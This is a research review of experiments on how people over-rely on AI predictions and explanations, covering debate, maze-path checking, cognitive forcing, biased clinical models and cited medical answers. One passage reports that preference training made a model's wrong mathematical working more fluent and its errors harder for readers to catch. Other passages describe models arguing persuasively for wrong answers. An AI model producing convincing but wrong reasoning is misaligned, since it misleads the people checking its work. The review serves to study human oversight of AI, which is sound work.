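Readers can spot a contradiction in the text itself and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it belongs there. This suggests that missing steps are especially risky for annotators who lack task knowledge, because a calculation that skips a crucial condition may look complete to them. However, Park and colleagues didn't compare experts with novices, and their everyday moral scenarios take no special training to judge. They also asked participants directly about errors, which probably made them look harder than annotators normally would.

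A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "clear", made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed their trust in the model. People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the model more (a correlation of 0.82), and those who trusted it more reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who agree with a model stop checking its reasoning. But careful readers would produce the same pattern, because finding an error should lower their trust.

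Explanations can help much more when readers have everything they need to check them. On the law-school logic questions used by Cohen and colleagues, a language model's explanations raised accuracy to 72.5%, while experts' explanations raised it only to 55.5%. Each question contained the facts needed to test the arguments, so even a model explanation that defended a wrong answer could help people find the mistake. It is less clear why the experts' explanations helped so little.

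### When arguments on both sides help

Whether two-sided arguments are worth using depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the science experiment, they lead to more correct judgements than an argument in favour if the model is right on fewer than about 64% of the items shown, which is close to the 60% calculated earlier for contrasting explanations in fact-checking. They do better than the trace only if the model is right on fewer than about half of the items.

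They also depend on the argument for the wrong side being weak. V3's argument against the correct answer to the integral mostly listed possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd, without finding any in the solution. A reader who notices how often the argument says "if" may guess that there is no real objection.

People who set out to defend a wrong answer can make a more convincing case for it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to questions about long stories, and paid them a bonus when they convinced a judge. The judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. They did best when they saw only quotes chosen by the writers, without the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022),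 in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then let each side answer the other, and accuracy still didn't improve.

A later experiment with language models was more encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, defended opposite claims. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another group questioned a single model that defended one claim, which was the wrong one half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

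The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with models. Just after reading, their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so people still chose the wrong claim about four times in ten after reading a debate. Opus 4.5 is a far more capable writer than V3, so two-sided arguments can apparently help even when a skilled writer argues for the wrong claim.

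## When an explanation makes checking cheap: the maze experiments

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make a wrong answer much quicker to check. In most of the experiments so far, checking an answer took nearly as much work with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, chose mazes as a task in which an explanation would save most of that work. In large mazes, people accepted far fewer wrong answers when a coloured line showed the model's route.

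### The discouraging results before the mazes

The maze experiments were a response to a series of studies in which explanations had made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or to answer law-school logic questions. They picked items on which the model was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

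Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 88% of the time with highlighted words and 89% without them. Explanations generally helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its answers in both cases.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighted words did about 5% better than people who saw only its answer and confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each item. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to ignore the model after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

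### Effort against reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is largely a choice, though people may not make it consciously. Their account goes as follows:

1. Someone who sees a model's answer can simply accept it, or can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the answer.
2. Accepting takes almost no effort but leads to a mistake whenever the model is wrong.
3. Engaging takes effort but makes a right answer more likely.
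4. People choose whichever option seems to offer the better return on their effort.
5. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes engaging a good deal cheaper than it would otherwise be.

The researchers give no formula, but a simple inequality captures the idea. Let r be the reward for a right answer, v the chance of being right after checking, q the chance that the model is right, as the person sees it, and e the effort of checking, in the same units as the reward. Checking is worthwhile when

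r(v − q) > e

Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, the person thinks the model is right 80% of the time, and checking would raise their chance of answering correctly to 95%. Checking is then worth 7.5 cents. If solving the maze feels like 10 cents' worth of effort and following a marked path feels like 3 cents' worth, the person will check the path if there is one and otherwise accept the model's answer. If a right answer pays only 1 cent, checking is worth 0.15 cents, and the person won't check even with a marked path.

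Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in the earlier studies, the reviews, which took about 17 seconds each, were too easy for an explanation to save much effort, while the arguments about logic questions were too hard to follow. That would explain why explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, but not why people accepted more wrong answers with them. To cause that increase, explanations would also have to raise q. If a fluent argument raises q from 80% to 90% in the example, checking is worth only 2.5 cents, and the person stops checking even a marked path.

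### Five studies with 731 people

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the starting point. A simulated model named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Easy mazes had 10 × 10 cells, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the test, so they couldn't learn which answers had been wrong.

Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the model's route, either drawn as a coloured line or written in words ("left, up, right, up"). When the model was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so every wrong answer came with a visible flaw.

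The first four studies measured how often people accepted wrong exits. The paper shows these rates only in plots, but its estimates appear to be differences in log odds, which convert to the odds ratios below. For example, a ratio of 5.7 means that someone who would accept 50% of wrong exits without the line would accept about 15% with it.

| Comparison | People | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
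|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit only, against exit and line** | | | |
| Easy mazes | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Medium mazes | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Hard mazes | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Hard mazes, with bonuses | 114 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 11.8 |
| **Route in words, against line** | | | |
| Medium mazes | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Hard mazes | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
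| **Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents** | | | |
| Hard mazes | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

The first study varied maze difficulty. The line clearly reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes, where it also raised accuracy. The researchers had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too but didn't find one. The estimated effect grows with difficulty, which fits the account. But the intervals overlap, and the paper reports no test of whether the line helped significantly more in hard mazes than in easy ones.

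The second study varied how hard the explanation was to check. People who had to match a list of directions to the maze accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line. They did no worse than people who had no explanation, so in this study a tedious explanation didn't make wrong exits more convincing. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because the researchers recruited new people for the directions and reused the first study's participants for the line.

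The third study tested how far a clearer display could reduce over-reliance. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue after the wall. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong exit, but the group saw only about 45 wrong exits in total, about three each, so the true rate could still be 6% or more. A real system that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could discard the answer without asking anyone.

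In the fourth study, each person did half of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. The higher bonus reduced over-reliance. This was a much stronger incentive than the one in the emissions experiment, since eight right answers at 50 cents would match the $4 that participants normally earned for the whole session.

The fifth study measured how much 76 people valued an explanation. They repeatedly chose between a maze with only the suggested exit, for 100 credits, and one with an explanation, for fewer credits. The program adjusted the offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for the line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for the route in words. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents. The results fit the account, but the study measured what people preferred, not how carefully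 they checked.

Together the studies are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable. They are weaker evidence about labelling, where the reasons are seldom complete and a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. The researchers had begun with a task much closer to labelling, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the model's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped that work early because the effects didn't look large, and they don't report the results. They think the task was too easy, because people could skim even five paragraphs for the right words.

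### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A justification that the model made up afterwards can therefore be more useful than an exact description of how it reached its prediction, if the justification makes the answer easier to check.

A marked path through a maze makes the answer easy to check. Someone looking for the exit of a 50 × 50 maze may have to explore many of its 2,500 cells and back out of many dead ends, but checking a marked path only requires following the line and looking for walls. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, whoever or whatever drew it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

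Checking the path can confirm that an exit is correct, but it can't rule an exit out. If the path crosses a wall, another path might still lead to the same exit, so the person has to solve the maze or guess among the exits. A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. If several exits are reachable and the task is to find the nearest, a valid path to one of them doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld suggest that people would then need to see the shortest path to each exit. Many labelling tasks resemble this version, because the annotator must decide which label fits best, and an argument for one label doesn't rule out the rest.

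Feature weights don't let an annotator verify a prediction about a stranger's income. In the invented bar chart from the income task, the bars added up to a 33% chance of earning more than $80,000, so the model predicted "below". An annotator can check the addition, but this shows only that the model followed its own weights, and the bars would still add up if those weights were wrong. Even if the weights were perfect, a third of people with that profile would earn more than $80,000, and the chart can't show which ones because everyone with the profile gets the same chart.

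Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide whether to lend money to strangers, with advice from a model that was wrong about four of the 12 applications. People followed its wrong advice 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 62.5% of the time when they saw how much weight it gave each feature. When they instead saw the profit or loss that the model predicted for each decision, they followed it 70.9% of the time, though the increase could be chance (p = 0.14). A forecast in dollars is easy to read, but a lender can't check it until the loan ends.

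Feature weights can still expose a serious error. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because models often make mistakes for believable reasons. A right answer can also come with a bad reason, and the person may then wrongly reject the answer.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that explanations had produced such a gain. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves, after the results were published. A paper they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues lists one of the five successes, a quiz game, among studies that had not shown such a gain.

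### Making people think first

If people accept wrong answers to save effort, another remedy is to make accepting them take more effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated model identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

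| | No model | Shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, model wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance on the choice of ingredient by a quarter, but they still did much worse on the model's mistakes than people who worked without the model. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the model was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people who were forced to think picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the model was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more sceptical of good suggestions as well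 as bad ones. That would be a worthwhile trade in active learning.

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues also report that, for the complete decision including the replacement, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. For the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% for people who don't.

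Every display with a model included an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the explanation's effect from the suggestion's. The effort account also has difficulty explaining the results. When the model was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so that food was missing from the on-screen ingredient list. Comparing a short list with a photograph takes little effort, yet people shown the suggestion from the start usually accepted it. Some may not have checked, and others may not have known which food mattered, since people working alone picked the right one only about half the time.

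Later work suggests that forcing needn't be a burden. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't add to mental effort, although users thought a different design was more helpful. But people who accept fewer mistakes don't always judge better. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person test of three measures: a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people rely on the model more appropriately.

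### Quick to read or quick to check

Recent experiments support the idea that checking matters, but also show that a short, clear explanation may not make checking easier. In the study of answers extracted from articles about endangered animals, Irons and colleagues found that people took 25 seconds per correct judgement with a language model's explanation, 33 with selected passages and 46 with the full article. Yet people with explanations caught the fewest errors. They couldn't open the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against.

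When the answer was a simple fact, accuracy was similar in all three groups, but when it was a list or summary, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article (p = 0.02). In the mazes, by contrast, explanations helped most when the task was hard. This difference makes sense if difficulty makes an explanation more useful only when the explanation itself proves the answer, as a marked path does.

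In Warren and colleagues' early trial sessions, people had the source documents at hand and plenty of time. When asked whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the model's prediction, and added a five-minute limit. These changes were reasonable for a study of AI advice, but they gave people in the final experiment less reason to check than the original task had.

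Written working in mathematics looks more like a path marked through a maze, because a reader can check each step. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Le Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 undergraduates a model's answers to competition problems, half with the working and half without. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. With about 150 judgements in each condition, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part and did well without the working, so it may have saved them little effort.

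The same study suggests that training a model on people's preferences can make its wrong answers harder to catch. The researchers used other language models as readers in place of the students, after finding that the two groups agreed moderately well (a kappa of about 0.5). They tested these readers only on wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the readers had accepted before seeing any working. When shown one small model's working, the readers caught 72% of these mistakes. After the developers had trained that model further on which responses people preferred, the readers caught only 60%. Zhu and colleagues think this training made the bad working more fluent and removed clues to the error.

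Readers benefited from added information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of an outside fact-check. Rewriting the model's working in a different style didn't help them. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since rewording can't give readers a way to check the answer if they didn't already have one.

### Where task knowledge fits

Everyone who took part in the maze experiments knew that a path can't go through a wall, so the experiments provide little evidence about annotators who don't know what a mistake would look like. He and colleagues apply the effort account to text labelling, where reading and checking written reasons is tiring. But effort may not be the only obstacle to checking.

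In the inequality, task knowledge could lower e, the effort of checking. A tax adviser sees at a glance that an income model has treated divorce as a sign of wealth, while someone else could work it out from a table of incomes but doesn't bother. Or knowledge could raise v, the chance of being right after checking. Someone who doesn't know how divorce relates to income, and can't find out, learns nothing from studying the chart. For that person, v is no higher than q, so no reward makes checking worthwhile.

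Fok and Weld allow for both obstacles. They draw on research into how groups recognise a right answer. It found that members who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognise a solution, and that the member who has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. People's accounts of their own habits don't show which obstacle matters more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of language-model users, a lack of expertise seemed to be the main reason some didn't check what they read. But one participant reported checking more when they knew less about the subject.

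An experiment could separate the two by varying both knowledge and pay. The researchers would teach a random half of the annotators the rules of a labelling task, then show both halves suggestions with explanations, some of which break those rules. Each person would earn 1 cent per correct label on some items and 50 cents on others. Another group would see the suggestions without explanations.

If knowledge mainly saves effort, higher pay should lead the untaught annotators to catch nearly as many wrong suggestions as the taught ones, without rejecting more right ones. But if annotators need the knowledge to judge whether a suggestion is right, higher pay should slow the untaught ones down without making them better at telling right suggestions from wrong. They might catch more wrong suggestions, but only by rejecting more right ones too.

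The evidence on pay is mixed. Pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, where everyone knew the standard for a correct answer, but a large bonus didn't stop fact-checkers from being misled by a wrong verdict that came with reasons. The emissions experiment fits the effort account in one respect, since people let more errors through when they had to type a correction. But its bonus was too small to show whether people missed errors because they hadn't read the rules or because they couldn't apply them.

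## Whether expertise protects: clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians' expertise helps them see through a model's bad explanations. They gave hospital clinicians predictions from models with a built-in flaw, and gave about half of the clinicians a picture that exposed the flaw, but the picture made almost no difference.

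### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. They judged two cases alone, to establish a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions.

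Some of the predictions came from a standard model, which the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models they had biased on purpose. One group of 231 clinicians saw only the predictions. The other 226 also saw heatmaps, in which colours laid over the X-ray mark the areas that most influenced the model. The medical news outlet The Hospitalist reports the changes from the baseline accuracy of 73%, in percentage points:

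| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, accuracy fell to about 62% without heatmaps and 64% with them. If the heatmaps had led every clinician to ignore the biased predictions, accuracy would have stayed near 73%. The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the loss, and this improvement was not statistically significant. If half of the six predictions were biased, each group made about 2,000 judgements with a biased model. Treating those judgements as independent gives a 95% interval for the heatmaps' benefit of roughly −1 to +5 points. The true interval is probably wider, because each clinician made several of the judgements.

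The loss came mainly from false alarms, in which clinicians diagnosed a disease that the patient didn't have. The heatmaps did little to prevent these, but they don't seem to have caused more of them. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, by contrast, a wrong verdict appeared to do more damage when it came with reasons. The difference may be that a heatmap doesn't include an argument for the diagnosis.

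The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a medical model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. In this experiment, clinicians could see that the logic was bad and still followed the model.

### Knowing medicine and knowing how to read a heatmap

Clinicians may have missed signs of bias in the heatmaps from one of the biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers trained a model to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The model gave high ratings to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because low bone density is a sign of age. On one published X-ray, the highlighted areas are outside the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia,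 but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

Every clinician knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. To treat the heatmap as a warning, they also have to know that colour on the spine means the model based its rating on the spine, so the rating contains little information about the lungs. A clinician who doesn't know this might take the colours for stray marks, or assume that they mark diseased tissue, as colour does on some other scans, and suspect a problem with the patient's bones. Either way, they could still treat the rating as a useful second opinion.

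Jabbour gives a similar account, saying that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. The experiment doesn't prove this, because some clinicians may have ignored the heatmaps, and others may have read them correctly but reasoned that the rating was still useful, since old age does make pneumonia more likely. Teaching a random half of the participants to read heatmaps, with examples of models that relied on the wrong part of an image, would show how much of the problem comes from not knowing how to read them.

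Radiologists can have the same difficulty with unfamiliar displays. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, they discussed three types of explanation from a model that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One type let them check individual lesions, which helped them find errors in those lesions but not in how the model combined them into a stage. Another was a diagram so abstract that they found it hard to interpret, even though they knew how to stage a cancer.

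The annotator in the income experiment who thought all the information pointed to a high income had a similar problem: they understood the features but not the chart. That experiment's practice test measured only how well people judged incomes, so the benefit Ghai and colleagues found among knowledgeable annotators may depend on the chart having been fairly easy to read.

### Where clinicians have benefited

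Explanations sometimes help clinicians. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, was 79.1% for those who saw only a model's predictions and 83.8% for those who also saw explanations. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.1 to 8.3 points. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy cases without explanations and 77% with them.

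That is the opposite of Jabbour's result, in which heatmaps did little to reduce false alarms. The participants may explain some of the difference, since radiologists read X-rays for a living and most hospital clinicians don't. The radiologists' task was also easier to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the model marked as a lesion and decide whether it is one, whereas diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure also depends on the patient's history and laboratory results.

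Other experiments have found little or no benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added, but the gain from the explanation was not significant. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners explanations in four formats, from decision trees to highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text the most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They scored 97.5% with a reliable model and 95.5% with an unreliable one, which left little room for improvement.

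### Doctors and lay people

The largest comparison of experts with non-experts is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In its first study, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Accuracy changed by the following number of points when people had the model's help:

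| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation increased both the gain in accuracy when the model was right and the loss when it was wrong, and the written one increased them most. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. The extra loss was barely significant (p = 0.035). At those rates, written explanations make lay people less accurate than the prediction alone if the model is right on fewer than about 58% of the photographs. The model was right on 83%, so they helped overall.

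GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often applied a real criterion to an ambiguous case. For example, when it mistook an irregular mole for melanoma, it cited the mismatch between the two halves. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and a lay person can't tell how much asymmetry is too much.

The second study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to type their own diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The model raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues report that experienced physicians benefited even when the model was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, without explanations.

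The two tasks are too different to settle whether expertise protects people, though the results seem to suggest it does. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they couldn't have fallen by 21 points. With hundreds of possible answers, they could also reject a wrong suggestion and still be wrong. The lay people started at about 70% and had only two options. Comparing how well the groups resisted bad advice requires knowing how often people in each group adopted a wrong prediction they wouldn't have chosen alone.

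Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly. They also recruited 320 medical students for the physicians' task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about a later version of the research, describes the effect as fading sharply with clinical training but not disappearing. In both studies, people did worse on the model's mistakes if they saw its suggestion before deciding for themselves, so training didn't remove the advantage of judging first.

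A study of treatment decisions allows a closer comparison because everyone had the same job. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate predictions made clinicians' treatment of respiratory failure less accurate. The effect was larger for nurse practitioners and physician assistants than for physicians, but physicians were affected too. Withholding the inaccurate predictions restored much of the accuracy, though clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment without it. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A labelling tool that hides its least certain suggestions could have a similar side effect.

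### Radiologists judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning

An expert might resist a wrong suggestion because they notice that its reasoning is flawed, or because they can see that the answer is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, provide some evidence about which reason applies. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications.

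Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But the rates at which radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own don't show this. The first two columns below combine the published rates for sound and flawed explanations:

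| GPT-4's diagnosis | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reasoning | Five ranked diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 92% | 75–88% |
| Wrong | 28% | 30% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who didn't. People who saw the ranked list followed its first diagnosis most of the time, even when it was wrong, so the reasoning seems to help catch errors only in comparison with the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses gives doctors the false impression that it is complete, so they stop looking for a sixth.

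Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it had to write out its steps and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still helped in an analysis that adjusted for this difference (p = 0.016), but the researchers found no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all the versions were equally right or wrong.

The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they adopted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. They probably recognised the right diagnosis from the scan. Expertise helps in this way with or without an explanation, but only on cases the expert can diagnose. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier clinical research, in which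 most types of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave a model's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

### When a wrong answer comes with a citation

Specialists can also be misled in their own field if the supporting evidence looks good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

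The most interesting cases are those in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians nearly always kept their right answer if no citation seemed to support CORA, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if one did. Twenty of these physicians had practised for at least ten years after their residency.

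In the 144 disagreements where the citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right 121 times. Physicians would have had 121 right answers if they had switched every time, but they had 101. Following an answer that seemed well supported was therefore a good strategy with this system, not carelessness, even though it led to the 15 lost answers.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations to answers. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Every physician also saw both the answer and the citations, so the study can't show how much the citations added to the answer's influence.

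The usual measure of over-reliance can overstate the AI's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). But physicians who couldn't see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

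### From a diagnosis to a training label

All of these experiments used written cases, photographs, scans or simulated consultations, and Jabbour's was an online survey. Nobody's health depended on the answers, so clinicians may have checked the predictions less carefully than they would have for a real patient. On a busy ward, though, they might have less time to check. Jabbour's participants were also younger than the average clinician, and the researchers had made the flaw in the heatmaps as obvious as they could, so a subtler flaw would presumably be even harder to notice.

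A diagnosis is also easier to revise than a training label. Doctors can order another test or change their minds when a treatment fails, but a label usually stays as it is once the annotator moves on. Someone labelling scans may have only the image and the model's suggestion, without the patient history that could give a doctor reason to doubt the suggestion. But both jobs can involve the same screen, showing a scan, a prediction and a heatmap, and hospitals and companies hire clinicians to label medical images.

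If clinicians labelled X-rays with help from Jabbour's age model, they would probably mark pneumonia too often in old patients. Collecting more labels wouldn't fix this, because the mistakes would all depend on age. A new model trained and tested on these labels could learn the same shortcut and still score well. A sample of scans that clinicians had labelled without seeing the predictions would reveal the problem if someone compared the results by age.
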